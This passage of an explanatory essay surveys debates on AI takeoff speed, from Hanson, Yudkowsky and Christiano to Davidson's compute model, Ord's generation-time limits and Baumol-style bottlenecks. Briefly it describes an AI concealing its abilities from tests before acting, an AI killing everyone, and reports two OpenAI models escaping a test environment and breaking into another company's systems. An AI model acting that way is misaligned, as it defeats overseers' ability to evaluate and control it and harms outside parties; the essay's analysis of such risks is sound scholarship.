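Hanson also objected to the size of the jump. He estimated that an AI would have to grow in ability by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to stronger than the world, and he understood Yudkowsky to mean this could happen within about a week. Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right. He expected it to take some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, followed by a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it acquired nanotechnology, and further gains after that. This is easier to believe, and it means even his hard takeoff might follow years of visible progress.

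Hanson never ruled out a local explosion, and in 2011 he said the chance was small but worth having some people work on. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be scanned human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than scanning. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. But the objection about small innovations does not depend on brain scanning, and it remains the best reason to doubt that a takeoff would happen inside one project. An explosion across many firms that copy one another could still be very quick.

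### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers's paper of 2010 gives the argument a form that does not depend on what happens inside any one project. Leaving out his exception for defeaters, it runs:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be superintelligence, which is as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.
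4. Therefore there will be superintelligence.

He supports the second premise with the concept of an extendible method, which people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Writing programs is probably extendible, and so is training neural networks, since larger networks with better training have kept producing more capable systems. Having children is not, because getting better at it would still produce children with human-level intelligence. As of 2026, the second premise is the best supported step of the argument after the first.

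The third premise relies on Good's loop, so it needs an assumption that rules out ever smaller gains that never pass a fixed level. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky quotes a later statement of it: among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence gives an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If the first machine has an ability of 1 and the second 1.5, the third has 2 and the fourth 2.5, and the sequence eventually passes any given level. The thesis would make superintelligence likely, but like Good's argument, it doesn't specify how fast the gains would come. Chalmers's "soon afterwards" means within decades.

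### A model of the feedback

To get a speed, economists and AI researchers usually model the efficiency of AI software, because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. Suppose that AI systems already do all the research on AI software, and that they run on a fixed stock of computers. Let A be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research, and let R be all the research effort so far. Choosing convenient units, with k as a constant:

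A = Rʳ and dR/dt = kA = kRʳ

The exponent r is the returns to research, the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R. The time between doublings follows in three steps:

1. For A to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
2. The software is twice as efficient as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling, so the research goes twice as fast.
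3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If r is exactly 1, the greater difficulty and the greater speed cancel out, and growth is exponential. Doublings take longer and longer when r is below 1, but when r is above 1 each is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. At r = 1.2, for instance, each doubling takes 0.891 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all of them together take 1 + 0.891 + 0.794 + … = 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.2 years.

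| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 14.5 years | 53 years | no finite time |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | 10 years | no finite time |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.2 months | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 2, the last doubling takes just over two weeks, which most people would call sudden. At r = 1.2, the full thousandfold gain takes more than six years, even though the curve is heading for infinity. Growth can therefore be a runaway in the mathematical sense without being a hard takeoff.

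Yudkowsky was right that his keyhole, r = 1, is a single point between slowing down and speeding up, but in this model a fairly wide range of values around it also gives a soft takeoff. For any r between 0.9 and 1.1, the first ten doublings take between about 8 and 14 years, which is soft by the definition Vinge gave in 2005. The starting speed also matters. If the first doubling takes a month instead of a year, every figure in the table is divided by twelve, and even r = 0.9 gives a thousandfold gain in a little over 14 months. So someone who denies that progress will accelerate could still have good reason to expect a fast takeoff.

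Ord points out that this models growing efficiency or a growing workforce, and not strictly growing intelligence. It may understate what would happen, because the AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors cleverer. But it also makes the strong assumption that AI does all the research. If people still had to do an essential part, their pace would limit the whole loop.

### Good ideas get harder to find

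In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of a runaway, including Chalmers, have given too little support for the growth they assume. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The standard example comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

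The feedback model already includes this rising difficulty. At r = 2, each doubling of the software takes 41% more research than the last, and at r = 1.2 it takes 78% more. Progress still speeds up because the research workforce doubles whenever the software does. Progress slows down only if the research required more than doubles each time. At r = 0.7, for example, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much research as the last.

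Chips show that a runaway is not ruled out just because ideas are getting much harder to find. While the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, the density of chips doubled about twenty times. That is roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of researchers, so r was about 5. Progress did not run away, because better chips did not produce more chip designers in anything like the same proportion. The figure can't simply be applied to AI software, and it leaves out the rising cost of factories.

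A critic could suppose that the returns are much worse, as in Vinge's half-serious law that software improves only with the logarithm of computing power. In this case, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", millions of artificial von Neumanns would achieve only slightly more than one, because the easy discoveries would already have been made. The machines might not be worth the cost of building.

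He answers that logarithmic returns are typical of crude methods. Chess programs that search through possible moves fit Vinge's law, but a human player seems to improve roughly in line with hours of study, because people learn the patterns of the game. He also appeals to human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns had not fallen sharply by the time it produced modern humans.

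This is reasonable evidence about progress up to human intelligence but weak evidence about progress beyond it. Yudkowsky tried to extend it by pointing out how much effort scientists waste on red herrings and silly ideas. He thought correcting such flaws would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

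Thorstad's criticism therefore does not refute the case for a runaway, but it does mean that defenders of that case have to show that r is above 1 for AI software and stays there for many doublings.

### Why the process must stop short of infinity

No program can become infinitely efficient, because a given computer performs only so many operations a second. As software approaches that limit, each further gain takes much more research, r falls below 1 and the doublings slow down. Ord lists several ceilings that progress might reach earlier. For example, neural networks may be far from the best possible design, and the available training data lack a lot of information about many subjects. Yudkowsky accepted that physical limits exist, but thought they did not affect his argument as long as they were far above the level of the human brain.

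Ord's paper is mostly about a different limit, the time it takes to complete one loop, which he calls the generation time. In the speed explosion, which Ord credits to Solomonoff's 1985 model, the generation time shrinks towards zero.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out how quickly machine generations must shorten for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. If the first generation lasts a year, and the second is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast and so on, the total time is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … years. This sum grows without limit, so infinitely many generations would never be completed. If the speeds instead increase as 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, infinitely many generations take about 1.64 years in total.

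Ord proves more generally that a true singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time and their gains to add up to an unlimited total. If every generation takes at least a day, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so ability stays finite however much each one adds. If generations get shorter fast enough, adding the same small amount each time is sufficient.

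Yudkowsky's favourite comparison, a nuclear chain reaction, shows how much the generation time can matter. In the first artificial reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, so the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to control it. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same factor of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

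AI research also has slow feedback loops, comparable to the late neutrons in a reactor. Ord estimates that designing a better way to train a large model takes months, and that developing a successor to today's chip-making technology takes decades. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if nothing else changes. The feedback model leaves out these differences by treating the loop as continuous. Once software is doubling every 16 days in the model, growth depends on a loop much faster than the ones that have produced the largest gains.

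Ord thinks growth would most plausibly accelerate as AI shortens the time between generations, settle into a very fast exponential once that time can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. This would fall well short of a singularity, but it could easily be a sudden takeoff. He notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress every year.

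### How much warning would there be?

At r = 1.2, the first two doublings take 1.89 years, rather than the 2 years they would take under steady growth. Someone watching noisy, real-world progress could easily miss the difference. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how soon a perfect observer could notice it.

In their model, improvements arrive at random times. Each multiplies the software's capability by a fixed factor, and greater capability makes the next improvement arrive sooner on average. The threshold for an explosion is still r = 1, but the date of the explosion now varies. As an illustration, they use r = 1.386 and an initial growth rate of one doubling every four and a half months. Without randomness, capability in the equations becomes infinite after 16.7 months. With random improvements that each double capability, this takes 19 months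 on average, and about 10 to 32 months in the middle 90% of cases.

The observer must decide whether progress is accelerating or growing at a steady exponential rate, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The observer sees every improvement as it arrives, and knows the starting rate and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if the feedback were real.

| Each improvement adds | Improvements needed | Capability by then | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
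|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Observers can recognise an explosion with most of the time before it still left if progress consists of many small improvements, but if it comes in a few large ones, they have no proof until almost everything has already happened. If Hanson is right that progress consists of thousands of small innovations, people would therefore have more warning, even if this did not prevent a runaway.

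These numbers are not forecasts, and real observers have much less information. They see papers and product releases, not a complete record of improvements, and they don't know the starting rate. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that not knowing the starting rate would by itself raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. Even for an observer who knew every parameter, the uncertainty about the date would shrink as the explosion approached but stay just as large in proportion to the time left.

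Uncertainty about r makes the forecast even less reliable. Under one illustrative distribution of r, restricted to values above 1, the median time to an explosion is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance it takes more than five years. The mean is infinite because values of r barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits.

Li and colleagues also find, in line with Ord, that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time. Growth would still be fast. With a three-month delay, the total number of doublings would itself eventually double about every six months.

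Ord also cautions that a clear acceleration need not lead to a singularity. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would conclude that it was heading for one, but a curve that continued in this way would stay finite at every date. Whether a singularity follows depends on how the loop behaves at every level of ability, and nobody can determine that from a few months of data.

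## The case for fast but continuous change

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will speed up AI research and that growth will eventually become explosive, but they disagree about the years before that. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that weaker AI will already have changed the world a great deal by the time anyone builds AI powerful enough to be decisive.

### Slightly worse AI comes first

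Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. He also argued that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If both claims are true, the transformation starts before the most powerful AI exists. Christiano thought the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

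He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before any AI is great at improving AI, some AI will be mediocre at it and will speed up research modestly. The runaway still happens, but it builds up from these smaller gains, which people can see.

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. He answered that evolution did not select for chimpanzees' ability at science or technology, so a few small changes could add a lot of ability that had been neglected. AI developers do aim at usefulness, and will quickly make any simple change that makes their product ten times better. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that forgot to have a sales department. When the company finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because nobody had been trying to sell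 anything. This weakens the comparison, though developers can want a simple improvement for decades without finding it.

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. If the first doubling took eight years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the economy would grow 16-fold in 15 years. Christiano called this "slow takeoff". *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes the term "smooth" instead, as opposed to "sharp".

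### Output might not move until the end

Yudkowsky went through the essay paragraph by paragraph in an online chat, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published with the conversation that followed. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, without first rising to 30%.

He accepted that every powerful system has precursors, but thought a precursor could have most of the technology and almost none of the effect. An hour before Fermi's reactor first sustained a chain reaction, it was very nearly able to, but it was useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added fairly little to earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance.

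He also gave reasons why economic output would lag. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay after that is bureaucratic, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. A self-driving car adds nothing to output until regulators let it on the road. An AI might also hide its abilities. One that could conceal 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait, but one that could conceal everything might act at once, so a small gain in ability would cause a very large change in behaviour.

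These are good reasons to distrust economic output as a warning sign, but weaker reasons to expect no warning at all. If regulators keep a self-driving car off the road, for example, people can still see that it can drive. Deception is a more serious problem, because it would affect tests of ability as well as economic statistics. Yudkowsky's forecast is also hard to check in advance, since every year of ordinary growth is consistent with it. World output is still growing at an ordinary rate in 2026, but this doesn't refute Christiano either, because he expects the fast doublings only once AI does a large share of the world's work.

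*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a simpler objection that doesn't depend on regulators or deception. AI could improve steadily but remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output until just before it took over. Christiano replied with a rough model in which total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total starts when AI produces about as much as people do. Four years earlier, AI produced only about a hundredth as much, so the total has already roughly doubled over those four years. The table shows the results for several AI growth rates, with human output growing at 3% a year.

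| AI output is multiplied each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% of human output | 3.1 times |
| 3 | 97% | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 32% | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 12% | 1.3 times |

The takeoff is slow by Christiano's test in the first two rows and fast in the last two, although AI output follows a smooth exponential in all four. So a takeoff can be fast by this test without AI skipping any levels.

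When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought AI output was growing more than threefold a year, but he expected several things to slow its effect on total output. People and AI systems produce more together than they would separately, which spreads the gains over a longer period. New computers and large experiments take time, and investment cannot keep rising at its recent pace. Even so, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he put less than 10% on a leap straight past the intermediate stages. By then he was much more confident that the takeoff would be continuous than that it would pass his test.

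### Davidson's model of 2023

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how long a continuous takeoff would take in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the switch within a year, whether or not they do.

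The main quantity in his model is effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If better algorithms achieve with one operation what took ten in 2020, effective compute is ten times the physical amount. The simulation then runs in a loop:

1. The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess was 20% at 10³² operations and 100% at 10³⁶, with the shares in between interpolated.
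2. AI takes over that share of the work in software research, chip research and the wider economy.
3. Software and chips improve faster, and a richer economy spends more on training.
4. The next training run is larger, so AI can do more tasks.

The ten-thousandfold gap in step 1 is one of the most important numbers, and Davidson had little to base it on. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about a hundred-thousandfold. A comparison with human brains gives a much smaller estimate. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher, so if that pattern held that far, a brain ten times larger would add around 120 points. An AI might get a similar gain from 10 to 100 times as much training. Davidson thought anything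 from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold was plausible.

Davidson treats bottlenecks more carefully. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks. People move to the other half, so twice as many of them work on each remaining task, and output doubles. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but this helps less and less, because the economy still needs the human half. Under Davidson's best guess for how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64, so the last tasks to be automated matter much more than the first.

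With his best-guess inputs, going from 20% to 100% took about twelve years if AI did not speed up its own development, and about five if it did. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, and the median fell to 2.9 years. A tenth of the simulations took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than twelve years. After allowing for what the model left out, he still gave a median of three years, but with a wider spread. He expected AI that matched professionals at every cognitive task to far surpass them within a year, unless people chose to slow down.

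In the median results, a decade before full automation, world output doubles every 21 years. The doubling time falls to 8.4 years with five years left, 2.4 years with two left, and eight months with one left. Growth passes through the intermediate rates, as Christiano predicted, but most of the acceleration happens within about two years. Davidson thought these growth rates were too high, because his model assumed that people put every new AI to work immediately.

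Davidson's original dates now look too late. His median for full automation was 2043, and his best-guess scenario assumed that investors would not fully recognize AI's potential until the 2030s. By early 2025, effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in his original settings. Full automation would also need only about 2 × 10³² operations, instead of 10³⁶, if the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, though that percentage is little more than a guess. With both changes, the same model gives a date of around 2030, with a range from 2026, which has almost passed, to 2035.

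Davidson had already found that a lower training requirement makes the takeoff shorter as well as earlier. If AI that can do every task is fairly easy to build, it can't be much harder to build than AI that can do a fifth of them. When he reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ operations, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

The model shows convincingly that smooth progress can be very fast, which was Davidson's reply to Christiano's use of the word "slow". It can't show that progress will be smooth, because Davidson assumed that ability rises continuously with research effort. He judged, separately from the model, that there was about a 6% chance of a jump around the human level worth more than ten years of progress. Someone who expects a new kind of AI to make the old training trends irrelevant, as Yudkowsky does, has no reason to accept the three-year figure.

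### Growth eras and a broken hyperbola

Hanson and Christiano both draw on the history of the whole economy. Hanson divides it into three eras of roughly steady exponential growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming sped up growth about 280-fold, and industry sped it up about another 60-fold. If AI began a fourth era with a speed-up in the same range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

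Hanson counts as a gradualist, but he forecasts output doubling every three months, which is sixteenfold growth in a year. His forecast rests on only two earlier transitions, and estimates of output before modern times are mostly guesses based on population.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that world output over the last 10,000 years also fits a single hyperbola. The industrial revolution can therefore count as continuous, because it lies on that trend, or as discontinuous, because it was abrupt on a scale of millennia. Christiano prefers the single curve, with AI as its next and faster stretch. A hyperbola gives centuries of warning, while in Hanson's scheme growth can be steady for centuries and then change within a fraction of one old doubling time.

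Von Foerster's population curve was projected to reach infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed, and its failure shows how hyperbolic growth of this kind can end. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, and more inventions meant more food, which supported more people. In the twentieth century, greater prosperity stopped leading to faster population growth. As parents became richer and better educated, got access to contraception, and saw fewer of their children die, they chose smaller families. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. Technology kept improving, but it no longer made the number of inventors grow at an increasing rate.

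Li and colleagues remark that hyperbolic growth has since come back as a hypothesis about software. AI could repair the link that broke when people chose to have smaller families, because a company can spend its revenue on chips and run more AI researchers on them. But von Foerster's formula left out family size, and a formula for AI research could also leave out whatever ends up stopping the growth, such as a shortage of electricity.

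### How often technology jumps

Individual technologies offer many more cases than whole economies do. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. The researchers extended each trend from its past rate and measured how many years early each new record arrived. If a record stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, a jump to 800 five years later would be 100 years of progress at the old rate, a discontinuity of 95 years.

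They counted any discontinuity of at least 10 years as substantial and any of at least 100 years as large. They found 88 substantial ones, of which 39 were large. Many of these came from patchy data with no clear trend, so the researchers also judged which were robust, meaning clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend. Only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused these 14, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends.

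The researchers deliberately looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower than a third. Large, robust jumps also accounted for only 14% of total progress in the average trend. Two of the trends concerned AI. The ratings of the best chess programs contained no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition made no jump of that size either when AlexNet, the neural network behind the breakthrough of 2012, won the field's main competition, though the earlier trend there covered only two years.

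The causes of the ten jumps are more informative than their number, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines each one. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump caused by a new principle. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, the Manhattan Project spent an enormous amount of money very quickly, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material to work.

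The jump in transatlantic speed in 1919 had a different cause. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, but aeroplanes had been getting faster for years without having the range to cross the ocean. If the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had been able to cross at its top speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Once aeroplanes could fly far enough, transatlantic travel gained sixteen years of improvement in aeroplane speed all at once.

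Yudkowsky and Christiano can both cite this example, because the underlying technology improved continuously while the measure passengers cared about jumped. AI could behave the same way if it steadily improved at parts of a job but could not be trusted with the whole job until it reached some level of reliability. But Grace notes that someone watching the right trends could have foreseen such a jump. Her example is intercontinental missiles, which had to be extremely fast to travel that far at all, so a forecaster who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the leap in 1957.

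One of the ten events looks like a much smaller jump if the expected trend is a hyperbola rather than an exponential. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in warship size. But warship growth had been closer to a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. Ship sizes did not keep following the hyperbola. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and shipbuilders took about four decades to make a larger ship.

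AI Impacts notes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity. This record of jumps is therefore weak evidence about how long a takeoff would last.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought a version of this view to a much larger audience in June 2025 with his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He argued that the takeoff had already started but would feel manageable to people living through it, because they quickly get used to wonders. Whittemore, in *Sam Altman on The Singularity*, highlights Altman's claim that the leaps between 2020 and 2025 were less plausible than those still to come by 2030. People may feel less surprised by the later leaps, but getting used to rapid change doesn't mean they can control it.

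Altman's later statements are hard to reconcile. On 25 July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Fortune (2026) presents this as an announcement that AI had crossed the threshold he had spent years preparing people for. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, disagree, and note that he said it days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. On another podcast, released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", which places it in the future. He may have been referring to a period when he spoke in July and to a turning point when he spoke in December, but he did not define the word either time.

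The more important change is in what Altman thinks should be done. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman said in December he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it goes. He wants governments to cap how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that people can still understand it and predict what it will do. He found it hard to say whether much smarter models would deliver the equivalent of a hundred years of progress or a thousand. In 2025 he said the takeoff would be gentle more or less by itself, but by the end of 2026 he was saying that governments would have to keep it gentle. His call for limits shows that he no longer takes a gentle takeoff for granted, but it is weak evidence that a dangerous speed-up is close, because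 he runs one of the companies the limits would bind and they could also hold back its competitors.

### What this view shares with Kurzweil

Altman doesn't think the limits need to be permanent, because he expects people to become smarter too. This is close to Kurzweil's idea that people who grow along with the technology can keep up. Like Kurzweil, Christiano and Davidson expect change to pass through every intermediate level, and they think measured trends are a better guide to the future than the idea of one decisive invention. Davidson assumes that AI equal to a human professional would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second to run, the same figure Kurzweil used for the brain in 2005.

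They disagree with Kurzweil about what happens when machines start doing the research. His curve looks much the same before and after human-level AI, and he puts the Singularity sixteen years after that point. In Davidson's simulations, the doubling time of software is about two and a half years when full automation is five years away, and falls to about ten weeks when it is one year away. Davidson's median date for AI that can do all cognitive work, 2043, is close to Kurzweil's 2045 for the Singularity, but Davidson expects superintelligence within about a year of such AI. Kurzweil's Singularity also depends on people merging with the machines, and Davidson's timetable leaves almost no time for that.

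## The case for automation one domain at a time

Kurzweil and Davidson both predict when AI will be able to do everything a person can. Other writers think that date matters less than it seems, because they expect machines to surpass people in one kind of work after another, at different rates, and in some kinds not for decades.

### Moravec's rising water

The best-known picture of this process comes from Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which compares human abilities to a landscape and improving computers to water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people are the high peaks. By Moravec's account, the flood began about fifty years earlier, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks, and had reached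 the foothills by 1998. He expected it to cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2048.

Tasks that are easy for people are often hard to automate, and vice versa, an observation now known as Moravec's paradox. Walking can be harder to automate than theorem proving, even though nearly everyone can walk and very few people can prove a new theorem. Moravec's explanation was that evolution made people strong at whatever has long mattered for survival and left them weak at things far removed from it.

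Moravec estimated that the retina makes about a million detections of edges and movements, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴. A person working through a calculation manages less than one step a second. The first electronic computers did a few thousand, which made them thousands of times faster than people at arithmetic but still several hundred thousand times too slow to replace one retina. In *Ripples and Puddles*, published by Edge, Moravec adds that it is plausible to think existing computers are fast enough for reasoning, but "preposterous" to think they are fast enough for sensing.

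The order in which domains are automated also depends on who pays for the computers. The computing power available to most AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines to it for the publicity. Even so, chess programs took about forty years to go from dreadful play to beating the world champion.

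Moravec's map has held up fairly well. AI systems in 2026 prove famous theorems, while robots remain clumsy compared with people. He was less accurate about social interaction, or at least conversation, which language models mastered well before robots had dexterous hands.

The picture doesn't specify how much land lies at each height, which is a serious gap when judging whether the change would be sudden or gradual. If the land slopes evenly, steadily rising water covers it steadily. But if most human work sits on one high plateau, the water could rise for decades with little effect and then cover almost everything at once.

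### A rolling frontier

A recent version of this view is Robinson's *The Singularity Is Not an Event*, on the blog of the survey research company CloudResearch. Robinson argues that the Singularity, by which he means AI surpassing human intelligence, has been happening for decades. He calls it "a rolling frontier", crossed at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016, and at detecting certain cancers in medical images in about 2020. Before each crossing, experts said the field needed something no machine had, and afterwards people decided the field had never really counted.

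Robinson thinks people can make tasks harder to automate. An AI agent can easily fill in a multiple-choice survey, but it has more trouble with spoken follow-up questions or software that checks for human mouse movements. He accepts that such obstacles only delay automation, but he thinks a few domains may never be automated, because people value the human being and not just the performance. He cites a study of more than 6,200 people who rated the same supportive messages as more caring when they believed a person had written them.

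Dating a crossing is harder than the argument suggests. Robinson dates the one for protein folding to about 2023 in one place and to 2020 in another. His early examples also come from machines built for one purpose. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, so its victory could not affect other domains, whereas a more general system's might.

A domain can be only part of a job. Radiologists do many things besides spotting tumours in scans, so we need some economics to work out what happens when machines take over some tasks but not others.

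### Why the slow tasks set the pace

Suppose AI does 80% of a job 100 times faster than a person, and the other 20% takes as long as before. If the job used to take 100 hours, the first part shrinks from 80 hours to 0.8, and the second still takes 20. The whole job now takes 20.8 hours, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the job would be only 5 times faster, so speeding up the AI further would add almost nothing. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

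The economist William Baumol described a similar effect across whole economies in the 1960s. Coey (2025) gives a simple model of it, with two industries, code and housing, and consumers who want equal amounts of both. Suppose there are 100 workers, each able to make one unit of either good. Fifty work in each industry, producing 50 units of each. If programmers become 100 times as productive, only one is needed, the other 49 move to housing, and the economy produces about 99 units of each good. A hundredfold improvement in one industry has not quite doubled output, and 99% of the workforce now builds houses. If programming continues to improve, growth falls towards zero. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes the same point, using think-pieces instead of code as its example.

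Baumol also described a "cost disease". A haircut takes as long as it did a century ago, but hairdressers' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, or nobody would cut hair. So haircuts become more expensive relative to machine-made goods, and services whose productivity barely improves take up a growing share of spending.

Coey's consumers are extreme, because they won't accept any extra code in place of a house. Economists describe the general case with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one thing makes up for less of another. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, total output Y depends on the output of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

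Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

They assume that σ is below 1, which makes every task essential. At σ = ½ the formula reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …. If the first task produces 10 units and all the others produce infinitely many, their terms are zero and Y is 10. Total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task. Economists call such tasks weak links. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who named his model after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

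*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies this to AI. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, goes through some of its examples. A desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, throughout the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. In another calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%.

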